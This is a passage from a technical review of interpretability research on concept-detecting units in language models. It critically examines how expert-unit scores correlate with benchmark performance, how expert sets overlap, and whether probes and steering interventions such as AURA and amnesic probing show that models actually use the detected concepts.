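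Only five of the ten models (BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa-large and XLM) had published results to compare with. Expertise has an r² of 0.892 with the overall GLUE score, but with five points a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.99. Four models have results on SQuAD 1.1 and three on SQuAD 2.0. The r² on SQuAD 2.0 is 0.937, but with three points, two unrelated quantities would have an r² at least that high about one time in six. The 17 measures also don't confirm each other independently, because they all come from the same few models.

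Recalculating the correlations from the published figures (the paper does not report this check) shows how much depends on single models:

| Predictor of the GLUE score | r², all five models | r² without RoBERTa-large | r² without XLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept expertise | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Model size (parameters) | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Number of units | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

If RoBERTa-large is excluded, model size predicts the GLUE score better than expertise does. RoBERTa-large is about as big as BERT-large but was trained better, and expertise reflects this difference in training, which size cannot capture. This is evidence for using expertise as a predictor, but it comes from only one model.

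DistilBERT counts against the claim. It is a compressed version of BERT with half as many units as BERT-base and a lower GLUE score, but its expertise is more than twice as high. One possible reason is that Suau and colleagues used a version of DistilBERT that ignores capitalization and a version of BERT that doesn't, so a single token in DistilBERT covers both "Bird" and "bird". The correlations look better on tasks where DistilBERT has no published result. MNLI, for example, has one test set with the same kinds of text as the training data and another with different kinds. Expertise has an r² of 0.771 on the first, with five models, and 0.944 on the second, where DistilBERT is missing. Leaving DistilBERT out of the first raises the r² to 0.94.

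Suau and colleagues chose the threshold γ between 0.5 and 1 that gave the highest mean r² with the downstream tasks, so the reported correlation is the highest of many. To check this choice, they split the tasks at random into a 60 per cent and a 40 per cent group, chose γ separately on each, and repeated this ten times. The two values of γ typically differed by 0.0004 for sense concepts and 0.0028 for homographs. But both groups include the same models, whose results on different tasks are strongly correlated, so the two values would be expected to agree. Testing whether the threshold generalises requires choosing it on some models and measuring the correlation on others, and five models are too few for that.

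Squaring the correlation also hides its sign. At the threshold chosen for homographs, BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT each acquired 17 homographs, XLM 16 and RoBERTa-large 15. RoBERTa-large has the highest GLUE score of the five and XLM the second highest. The correlation between homographs acquired and GLUE score is about −0.96, but its square, 0.92, looks like strong support for the claim. Because it used the squared value, the search for γ could not distinguish a threshold at which better models acquire more homographs from one at which they acquire fewer. The combined correlation stays positive because sense concepts make up 82 per cent of the set.

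A model with more units is more likely to contain an excellent one. Unit count cannot be the whole explanation, since XLM, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large all have 221,184 units and their expertise follows the order of their GLUE scores. But unit count alone has an r² of 0.61 with the GLUE score. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of random units from each model, say 41,472, and calculate expertise on those. Architecture also matters. Herbst and colleagues found an advantage for single neurons in mixture-of-experts models, so such a model might have high concept expertise without performing better on any task.

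Nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat the correlation on later models. The nearest evidence comes from the Pythia models, which share a design and training data and differ mainly in size. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that larger Pythia models had more expert units per concept, even after dividing by the number of neurons, and that the gap widened at stricter thresholds. They suggest that this specialisation may help on downstream tasks, but they did not measure performance. Results from a handful of models often fail to generalise. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ran four experiments on 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and only the world-map experiment gave consistent results across all 17. The other main findings depended on the size or family of the model, or on how the experimenters selected units.

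### Overlap between expert sets

With many concepts, a researcher can also ask which ones share units. For each concept, Suau and colleagues took the 1 per cent of units with the highest AP. If S(q) and S(v) are these sets for concepts q and v, the overlap is

Ω(q, v) = |S(q) ∩ S(v)| / |S(q) ∪ S(v)|,

the Jaccard similarity already used to compare repeated draws of sentences. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005.

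In RoBERTa-large, "chair" as a seat overlapped most with "table" (0.458), "bed" (0.361) and "cup" (0.341). "Chair" as a professor's position overlapped most with "fellow" (0.371), "director" (0.297) and "administration" (0.243). Neither meaning was among the other's five closest concepts. Suau and colleagues see this as evidence that the model takes meaning into account. They also suggest that a concept whose definition is unknown, such as a cluster of sentences on which a dialogue system fails, could be interpreted by looking at its closest concepts.

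The concept for a professor's chair had its highest overlap, 0.575, with the homograph concept that separates the two senses of "chair". Part of this overlap arises because the positive sentences for both concepts come from the same source label.

One per cent of RoBERTa-large's units is about 2,200, but the median number with an AP of at least 0.95 is seven. Most of the units in each set are therefore mediocre detectors, which are the most likely to respond to a topic that several concepts share. The neighbours of some other concepts fit this explanation. "Telephone" overlapped with "subscriber", "talk", "user" and "message", which people write about on the same pages as telephones. "Suspension" in the sense of a pause overlapped with "recovery", "season" and "prospect", perhaps because many of its sentences were about banned or injured athletes. OneSeC assigns its labels by Wikipedia category,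 which makes shared topics especially likely.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect with facts. It searched a 13-billion-parameter model for neurons that respond to a relation (a type of fact, such as who founded a company) and neurons that respond to a concept (the kind of thing the fact is about). Two relations generally shared neurons when they concerned the same or similar concepts. Most of the neurons belonged only to a relation or only to a concept.

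To interpret an overlap, a researcher needs to know how high it could be by chance and its maximum possible value. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measures both for OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained to write code. The concepts are 188 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop and the built-in function "len". For each one, Wilam generated prompts that use the element normally and prompts that contain the same word in a string, a comment or another role. Wilam then took the difference between each neuron's mean activations on the two kinds of prompt, which removes whatever the word alone contributes. Wilam divided this difference by the usual spread of the neuron's activation on ordinary code and kept the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest values.

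Overlap here is the share of one set that also appears in the other, so two random sets overlap by 0.05. To estimate the highest overlap to expect, Wilam generated all the prompts a second time and compared the two resulting sets of neurons for the same element. For the "for" loop, this was 0.87. The loop overlapped by about 0.26 with the use of "for" in a list comprehension (a one-line way of building a list). Loops at the start of a line and indented loops, where the model reads "for" as two different tokens, overlapped by 0.49, so neither the word nor its role fully determines which neurons respond.

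The chance level of 0.05 is probably too low for real neurons. Wilam found that some neurons belong to the sets of many elements, and appear in these sets up to five times as often as they would if neurons were spread evenly across them. Two unrelated concepts will then overlap by more than 0.05 because both include these common neurons. The average overlap between unrelated pairs is a better baseline.

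Wilam's results also depended on the code surrounding a concept. Python's "with" statement tends to appear near certain other statements, and the prompts that used it contained more of them than the comparison prompts did. Correcting the imbalance moved the reading for "with" by 5.5 times the difference between two random sets of prompts, and changed which neurons Wilam would have named. For the "for" loop, the shift was 2.95 times that difference, and the named neurons stayed the same. Topic causes a similar problem in sentences about birds, and few concept datasets let researchers correct for it.

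### Comparison with human judgements

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested whether expert sets overlap more for concepts that people consider similar. For word pairs from MEN, they calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two words' expert sets in Pythia models and correlated it with the human ratings. In the fully trained models, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.79. It was at most 0.25 when they used embeddings of the single words (the vectors a model assigns to them) instead. They report that the similarity of expert sets matches human ratings as closely as people's ratings match each other.

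Model size made little difference, and a model with 70 million parameters did about as well as one with 12 billion. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be too easy to reveal differences between the models. These results seem to conflict with the idea that expert units explain a model's general ability, since larger Pythia models have many more of these units but are no closer to human judgements of similarity.

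The embedding baseline is weak because it gives the model one word without context, whereas each expert set draws on 400 sentences written to a dictionary definition. Its score of 0.25 is also low for MEN, where older fixed word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe commonly reach 0.7 or more. A correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 is therefore about what good word vectors achieve. The published version of the study adds sentence embeddings and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and reports that expert sets beat both significantly. The most informative comparison would average the same model's hidden representations over the same 400 sentences for each concept and compare those averages. If they did as well, the similarity structure would be a property of the whole layer, and the expert units would be one of several ways to recover it.

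Shared topics could also produce the overlap. Sentences about dogs and sentences about cats are both likely to mention owners, homes and food. A unit that responds to household pets ranks both sets of sentences above most of the negatives, which come from unrelated concepts, so it joins both expert sets. The threshold that gave the best match with human ratings was 0.5, the loosest, which lets in many such units. Shared vocabulary is not enough without training, because the same sentences gave no significant correlation after a single training step. But a trained model has units for topics as well as for words.

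A researcher could measure the effect without a language model by counting the words in each concept's sentences and comparing the counts for each pair of concepts. If these comparisons agree with human ratings as well as the expert sets do, the sentences alone can account for the result. A second test would have a model write sentences about every concept on the same few topics, such as airports, and check whether dogs and cats still share more units than dogs and boats.

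### Parent concepts and their members

Fedzechkina and colleagues also looked for hierarchies. They chose ten parent concepts with four members each, such as "animal" with cat, dog, cheetah and horse. For each parent, they found the expert units that all four members shared and calculated what percentage were also experts for the parent. In the largest model, this ranged from 32 to 76 per cent across parents.

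They compared this with two baselines. One gave each parent four random words, such as "animal" with jacket, liver, doctor and red. The other used the members of a different parent, such as "animal" with sock, shirt, jeans and jacket. In the fully trained model with one billion parameters, neither baseline exceeded 11 per cent for any parent, while the real shares ranged from 15 per cent for "occupation" to 84 per cent for "vehicle". The second baseline is the stronger control because it shows that the result doesn't come from parents having large expert sets or from units that respond to almost everything.

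Some of the percentages for the smallest model may be based on very few units. They include 14.29 and 85.71 per cent, which are one seventh and six sevenths, so a single unit might change them by 14 percentage points.

The members overlapped more with each other than with their parent. For example, "motorcycle" and "bicycle" shared more experts than either did with "vehicle". If the units for "dog" were simply the units for "animal" plus some extra ones, we would expect a strong overlap with the parent. The instruction not to name particular types of a concept may have weakened this overlap, since sentences for "vehicle" should never mention motorcycles or bicycles. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest instead that members may appear in more similar contexts than a member and its parent do. This is also a version of the topic explanation.

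Work on SAEs gives another reason to be careful with hierarchies. Zhang and colleagues took 37 pairs of SAE features and, for each pair, wrote a rule describing the tokens on which both features are active. They then looked for the feature, or group of features, that best covered all the tokens matching the rule. In 24 pairs this was a third, much larger feature. A language model assessed 23 of these larger features and judged 12 to be unrelated in meaning. For one pair the shared tokens were farming terms, but the larger feature was active on everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the upper feature with any such hierarchy, because a very broad feature covers many narrow ones regardless of meaning.

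The hierarchy of concepts in Pythia emerged around step 4,000 of 143,000, but the expert units took longer to settle. Before about step 36,000, the expert set for a concept overlapped little from one saved version of the model to the next, and sets chosen with stricter thresholds took even longer to settle. A list of expert units from one version of a model may therefore be wrong for a slightly later version, even if both organise their concepts in the same way.

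### Where the detectors sit

At a threshold of 0.95, the number of sense concepts fell less from shallow to deep layers in RoBERTa-large than in GPT-2 Large. Suau and colleagues suggest that models built to generate text accumulate concepts early, as others had observed in image generators. Step B of the feed-forward block acquired about 3.5 times as many concepts as step A of the attention block, though it has only a third more units.

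Pythia models also generate text, but their expert units are concentrated in early layers only at the strict threshold of 0.9. At 0.5, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the number of expert units in feed-forward blocks rises with depth, and that the first attention layer and the deep ones also contain many. The feed-forward blocks had more expert units overall, even after a correction for the number of neurons in the smaller models.

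The threshold probably affects which kind of unit passes. Word detectors, which are likely to be in early layers, get nearly perfect scores when every positive sentence contains the keyword. A deeper unit that responds to animals or the countryside gets a moderate score for "bird" and passes only the loose threshold. If this is right, the 2020 finding shows where a model detects words.

Suau and colleagues counted the concepts for which a layer has at least one good unit, whereas Fedzechkina and colleagues counted the good units. A layer with 500 good units for "dog" and none for any other concept would rank very low by the first count and high by the second.

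After subtracting the contribution of the word itself, Wilam found neurons for the "for" loop in all 24 layers of OpenCoder-1.5B. The layer with the strongest response was an unreliable measure of location, since it changed for 41 per cent of the Python elements when Wilam left out the last layer. Wilam therefore compares sets of neurons across the whole network instead of layer by layer. Anyone who reports a location should give it at several thresholds, divide each layer's count by its number of units, and use negative examples that contain the keyword.

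### Choosing the list of concepts

Concept expertise is a share of the concepts on a particular list, and the 2020 list contains nouns that had more than 100 labelled sentences in OneSeC. The list is not a random sample of what a model might know, because it leaves out verbs, emotions in dialogue and most abstract properties. If its 1,641 concepts are treated as a random sample, a share of 15.4 per cent has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

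A researcher can list every concept in a programming language, but no one has such a list for English. Wilam's inventory takes every element of Python 3.12's grammar that appears as its own text and every public built-in name. That gives 206 concepts, of which Wilam built prompts for 188 and could reliably read 169.

Researchers can also take concepts from the model itself. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's *Transformers Concept Net* contains about 39,000 concepts from five models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Its developers ran 250,000 news sentences through each model, grouped the vectors of words in context into 600 clusters per layer, and had ChatGPT label the clusters. One cluster in layer 12 of BERT contains places in California, a concept few people would have put on a list. Every layer gets 600 clusters, so the number of concepts can't be used to compare models. The clusters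 also come from whole hidden representations, so they don't show whether any single unit detects a concept. A researcher could test this by using a cluster's sentences as positives and scoring units on them.

A broad test also needs a score that can show differences. Wilam trained linear probes to separate normal uses of 164 Python elements from the comparison prompts. Their median accuracy was 0.653 on an untrained model and already 0.998 at the first saved stage of training. At each later stage examined, between 145 and 148 of the 164 probes had an accuracy of at least 0.99. Concept expertise based on such probes would therefore be close to 90 per cent throughout training and show little about how the model changed. The result also suggests caution about the low homograph figures of 2020, since a probe might separate two meanings of "chair" that no single unit separates.

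## Testing whether the model uses what was found

A probe or a unit can score perfectly even if nothing later in the network responds to what it detects. Later layers receive a unit's value through weights. If those weights are close to zero, or if another unit cancels the effect, the model will make the same predictions whatever value the unit takes. Belinkov describes a 2021 experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on datasets where every example had the same value of some property, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

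Testing this requires an intervention. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures the effect of a unit as the average, over many prompts, of

log p(correct word) − log p(correct word, with the unit set to 0).

It also ranks the same units by how much knowing their activation reduces uncertainty about the label, as a detection score does. The two rankings can disagree because the second doesn't use the model's predictions.

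Researchers can switch a unit on in a text without birds, which tests whether the unit is sufficient to bring birds into the output. They can also switch it off in a text about birds, which tests whether the unit is necessary. Suppose two units both equal 1 in every bird sentence and 0 in every other sentence, so each has an AUROC of 1.0. What the tests find depends on how the later layers combine the two units:

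| Later layers respond if | Unit 1 set to 1 in a sentence without birds | Unit 1 set to 0 in a bird sentence |
|---|---|---|
| either unit is active | They respond, so unit 1 is sufficient | They still respond, so unit 1 is not necessary |
| both units are active | They do not respond, so unit 1 is not sufficient | They stop responding, so unit 1 is necessary |

### Switching expert units on

The best-known test of expert units is the one that made GPT-2 Large write about sparrows. In the paper that describes it most fully, Suau and colleagues start from a formula for text x that contains a concept c:

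p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) × p(x).

The first factor is the probability that the text contains the concept, and the second is the probability of the text as ordinary language. Other methods compute the first factor with a separate classifier, but Suau and colleagues hypothesise that the expert units inside the model already compute it.

Their intervention takes the k units with the highest average precision for the concept. While the model writes, it fixes each of them at

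the average, over the positive sentences, of the unit's largest activation in the sentence.

The units keep this value at every token, whatever the text. Raising k should strengthen the concept until the damage to p(x) outweighs the gain. The collapse into repetition described earlier, at about 200 bird units, involved only 0.048 per cent of the units scored.

They measured the effect more systematically with gender. They gave GPT-2 Medium 1,037 openings such as "The nurse said that" and generated 100 continuations of each for every value of k they tested between 0 and 300. They then looked for the k at which the model was equally likely to continue with "she" or "her" as with "he" or "his". Reaching parity took a median of about 15 units for the concept "woman" and about 4 for "man". The openings that needed more than 20 units mostly involved stereotyped occupations, such as "nurse" when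 the model had to write "he" and "warrior" when it had to write "she". In general, the more the model had favoured one gender beforehand, the more units it took to balance the pronouns.

They compared the quality of the text with that of two rival methods. FUDGE trains a separate classifier to predict whether a topic will come up later in the text, and uses it to adjust the probabilities of the next word. PPLM shifts the model's internal states towards a list of words. They measured quality by perplexity, which reflects how poorly another language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 70 means that the other model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely tokens.

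| Method | Median perplexity at parity, "woman" | Median perplexity at parity, "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM | 288.2 | 262.5 |

FUDGE and PPLM worked from a one-word list, "woman" or "man", and Suau and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might have helped them. On the openings that needed the strongest intervention, FUDGE reached parity only when it produced that word with a probability above 0.9. Fixing the expert units left that probability close to its original level.

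An effect like this could come from disturbing any 30 units, so Suau and colleagues also tested whether the ranking matters. They fixed the top 30 units for "man" and measured the probability of "he" after "The nurse said that". They repeated this with the units ranked 31 to 60, 61 to 90 and so on, and with ten random groups of 30. A matching test used "woman" and "The doctor said that". The top 30 had the largest effect in both tests, and the effect tended to fall further down the ranking. But it rose again for the units ranked 121 to 150 in one test and 91 to 120 in the other. They suggest that the ranking misses some good units or that the method should consider units jointly. The evidence that average precision ranks units by their influence therefore comes from two prompts, with an exception in each.

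All of this is evidence of sufficiency. Intervening on 15 units can make a model write "she", but the model may normally choose its pronouns in some other way.

### Switching expert units off

Suau and colleagues reported in the same paper that setting expert units to zero does not remove a concept, but they gave no figures. In 2024, Suau and other colleagues tested this for toxic language in MPT-7B. Zeroing a small number of the top-ranked toxicity units reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.1 at the best setting. Zeroing more than about 2,000 made the model's language worse and its output more toxic. Halving the activations instead let them intervene on about 4,000 units, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.92.

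Both methods require a search for the best k, and the second also for the best multiplier. To avoid the search, they proposed AURA, which multiplies every activation of unit m by

αₘ = 1 − 2(AUROCₘ − 0.5)

if the unit's AUROC for toxic sentences is above 0.5, and leaves other units alone. A unit with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90 per cent of its activation, one at 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector is silenced. Because the multiplier never changes, it can be built into the model's weights once, at no cost in speed. The proportionality matters a great deal. When they applied zeroing or a single multiplier to every unit above 0.5 in MPT-7B, perplexity rose above 1,000.

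They measured toxicity by having each model continue 5,000 prompts and scoring the continuations with a classifier. The table shows four of the seven models in their main comparison, with changes in perplexity in brackets.

| Model | Toxicity, unchanged | Toxicity, top k units zeroed | Toxicity, AURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 (+0.06) | 0.187 (+0.34) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 (−0.01) | 0.180 (+0.52) |
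| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 (+1.94) | 0.218 (+1.98) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 (+0.54) | 0.173 (+0.72) |

Suau and colleagues' headline result is for Mistral-7B, where AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72. But on that model zeroing cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7 and raised perplexity less. Zeroing also reduced toxicity more on Llama 2, although it lowered the average score on five common-sense tests from 0.531 to 0.489, while AURA left it at 0.529. The comparison favours zeroing somewhat, because they reported zeroing at the best k they found for each model. They point out that Mistral and Llama 2 both use a gated feed-forward block, but leave open why this would matter. Whether zeroing removes a concept evidently depends on the model.

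Damping thousands of units could change the output just by damaging the model, so such a study needs a control. Suau and colleagues halved the activations of random sets of units in MPT-7B, in five runs. Perplexity rose but toxicity hardly changed, so the reduction in toxicity from their method depended on which units they chose.

Random units can be too weak a control, however. If toxicity units are in influential layers or are unusually active, silencing them will have a larger effect than silencing typical units, whatever they detect. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that judge cognitive impairment from speech, uses two stricter controls. For every set of selected neurons, it draws 20 random sets with as many neurons in each layer as the selected set. For the eight sets with the largest effects, it also draws 20 sets whose neurons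 match the selected ones in how often and how strongly they are active.

Another safeguard is to measure something that the intervention should not change. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* switched off neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that respond selectively to Chinese. The model became much worse at predicting a Chinese sentence but not an English one.

A significant effect can still be small, or inconsistent with the name given to the units. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* suppressed seven to nine neurons that a sparse probe had linked to false answers. Accuracy fell by about 2.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 0.9 on another, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers did not have this effect. The model seems to use these neurons, but if their main function were to produce false answers, suppressing them would probably raise accuracy.

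### Erasing what a probe reads

A trained probe spreads its weights over a whole layer, so there is no short list of units to switch off. Researchers can instead remove the direction that the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by training a linear probe with weights w and replacing each hidden representation h with

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w.

Removing the probe's direction makes its score the same for every input, but a new probe may still find the concept along another direction. The researchers therefore trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then let the model continue from the altered representations and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

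The experiment had two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, to measure the damage that any removal does. The second gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its final step. If performance recovered, losing the labels was enough to explain the drop.

The tests covered six grammatical properties in the last layer of BERT, where each hidden representation has 768 numbers. Before any property was removed, the model predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, a high score because the words were visible in the input.

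| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal (%) | Words predicted after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
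| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced it a lot, mainly on words such as "and", "of" and "a". When the words were hidden, accuracy fell from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance to the model. The correlation over six properties is close to zero, but six is too few to rule out a moderate one. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a property can be easy to decode but unused, at least in the last layer, though removing phrase boundaries from a middle layer did have some effect when the words were hidden.

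The dependency result is hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 dimensions leaves the model with very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared the original eraser with two that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all others. LEACE provably leaves no linear information about the property. Each cell gives the percentage of words the model predicted correctly, first with the property removed, then with the same number of random directions removed instead.

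| Eraser | Dependency | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

The original eraser failed the control on two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones it had found. In this repetition it removed 779 directions for dependencies, more than the model's 768 dimensions, so the random control wiped out practically everything. The erasers that removed fewer directions passed the control every time and caused much smaller drops. Removing all linear information about dependencies with LEACE lowered the model's performance by about 7 percentage points, compared with 85 for the original eraser. Mean projection caused twice as large a drop as LEACE,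 so the size of the effect is uncertain even with a good eraser.

For a yes-or-no concept such as "bird", mean projection removes only the direction of the difference-of-means probe. Removing one random direction out of 1,280 will almost never matter, so a fairer control would remove a direction along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

### The best units for decoding and the units the model uses

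Antverg and Belinkov describe the second pitfall of analysing single neurons as confusing the information a model encodes with the information it uses. They first used classifiers to compare their three rankings of neurons, then tested the same rankings by changing the top k neurons in multilingual BERT and checking which word the model predicted.

Setting units to zero revealed little. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the predictions. The errors that did appear were mostly common words or meaningless punctuation, and zeroing the lowest-ranked units sometimes worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked.

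So they tried moving units towards another label. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, they added to each chosen unit

α × (the unit's mean for feminine words − its mean for masculine words),

with α falling from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest-ranked. The intended result is the same word with a different ending, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept" after a change of tense. With 50 units in layer 2 for Spanish gender, this succeeded for 37 per cent of words, and the error rate of 49 per cent included some unintended changes. Zeroing the same 50 units caused 1 per cent errors and no intended changes.

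The table gives the share of intended changes in layer 12 at the point where changing more units stopped helping, and the number of units needed to reach that point.

| Property | Linear probe's ranking | Gaussian ranking | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 units | 41%, 120 units | 46%, 30 units |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 units | 16%, 140 units | 40%, 80 units |
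| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 units | 16%, 110 units | 35%, 60 units |

The Gaussian ranking was best for decoding from a few units but worst here. The difference in means, which requires no training and was usually worst for decoding, generally needed the fewest units and produced the most intended changes. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, it tied for best with the linear ranking.

Part of this advantage comes from the test itself. The intervention moves each unit in proportion to its difference in means, and the ranking that did best picks the units with the largest differences, so the intervention moves its units the most. A ranking by average precision ignores the scale of a unit and would not benefit in this way. The experiment is still good evidence that a ranking's success at decoding does not carry over to intervention.

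### Redundancy and unnatural activations

An intervention that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model does not use a concept. The hundreds of units that Antverg and Belinkov could zero without effect may have been irrelevant, or other units may have carried the same information. Later layers can also recover what an intervention removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The erasure removed only linear information, so later layers could recover the parts of speech from nonlinear traces. Researchers can guard against these problems by switching off larger groups of units, including those whose activations resemble the best unit's, and by checking with a probe on later layers that the concept is gone.

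An intervention that changes the output can also mislead, because it may put the model in a state that no text would produce. If a unit's activation is usually between 4 and 6, and is 6 for birds, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received, not a signal for "no birds". Setting the unit to its average disturbs the model less. Fixing units at the average of their peaks can also produce an unnatural state. A bird unit might reach 8 at the word "heron" and stay near 0 elsewhere, but the 2022 method holds it at about 8 on every token, together with all the other chosen units. This probably caused the repetition of "bird" at 200 units.

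Activation patching copies activations from one real sentence into another, which keeps each value realistic, though the combination may still be unusual. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) copied selected neurons' activations from AI-written texts into human-written ones to test whether those neurons were sufficient for a verdict of "AI", and did the reverse to test whether they were necessary. Because the verdict came from a probe, the experiment identifies the neurons that the probe depends on. To show that BERT uses them, patching would have to change BERT's own predictions.

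Researchers also have to check that steered text still makes sense. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when instructions conflicted, an automatic checker gave one setting a score of 0.276 although 98.3 per cent of its outputs were stuck in repetition loops. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that the strength at which text stops making sense depends on the concept, so comparing two concepts at the same strength can be unfair. A study should try several strengths and report fluency at each.

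### Do good detectors also steer?

Since 2025, many studies have examined whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one to add to the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from the difference in means to one that also adjusts for how units vary together. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families, and held the side effects of steering constant. The best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and directions closer to the difference in means worked better for steering. In AxBench, too, the difference in means steered better than a linear probe that detected concepts equally well.

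A small example suggests why. Suppose unit 1 carries a bird signal plus noise, and unit 2 carries only the same noise. The best detector is unit 1 minus unit 2, which cancels the noise. But adding that direction to the activations also lowers unit 2, which has nothing to do with birds. The difference in means between sentences about birds and other sentences is zero for unit 2, so adding that difference changes only unit 1.

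In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and the model usually invented an answer. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, and a single neuron in layer 15 did so with 88 per cent accuracy. Yet adding the difference in means made the model refuse less often. Amplifying a matching SAE feature by up to 50 times did not change how often it refused, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two kinds of name.

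Another direction, built from the output weights of words such as "cannot", did produce refusals, but it was a poor detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7, and was nearly at right angles to the detecting directions. This angle is less informative than it may seem, because two of the detecting directions were nearly at right angles to each other, although both separated the names almost perfectly. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, many directions can separate 50 invented names from 50 real ones, and training a probe does not favour the one that the model uses.

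A direction that detects a behaviour sometimes also controls it. When the same model produced JSON, one direction detected whether it would write a code-block marker, and adding that direction stopped the model from doing so every time. None of 100 random directions had that effect. Galeone and colleagues also found that a direction computed from the activations was nearly at right angles to this one, so a researcher who had started from a concept dataset might have missed it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found a mismatch similar to the one for invented names. The direction expected to steer best if class separation were what mattered reached a steering score of only 0.156, while the best score was 0.530.

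Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*) explain the mismatch for SAE features by distinguishing features that respond to the input from features that affect the output. They listed the words that each feature's direction makes more likely. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature once, after the neutral opening "In my experience,", and measured how much more probable the listed words became. In Gemma 2, features in early layers tended to have high input scores, features in late layers tended to have high output scores, and few features had both. A feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero, and amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school".

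Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test and dropped features with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the figures originally published for AxBench. In their own repetition, however, the strictest filter raised the score of SAE features from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (1.2 times). The filter also discards the concepts whose features fail it, while the competing methods were tested on all concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen, who kept only features that matched a concept well, found that a filter of this kind made little difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, as Arad and colleagues do, that the features with the highest detection scores are not the best ones for steering.

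Other results are more favourable to detectors. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that directions useful for detecting a concept can also steer towards it, but that the best vectors for each purpose can be very different. *TopK Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that only a few neurons in a layer are active at a time. Amplifying one neuron that responded to the concept "work" led the model to write much more about work. The evidence consists of sample texts, but it fits the idea that single units are better for steering when a model's design keeps them specialised.

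A researcher with a shortlist of bird units can apply Arad and colleagues' output test to each, which takes one short run of the model per unit. It also helps to check where in the sentence each unit peaks. A unit that makes the word "bird" more likely is probably most active just before the word, when the model is about to predict it, while a unit that detects the word is active on the word itself.
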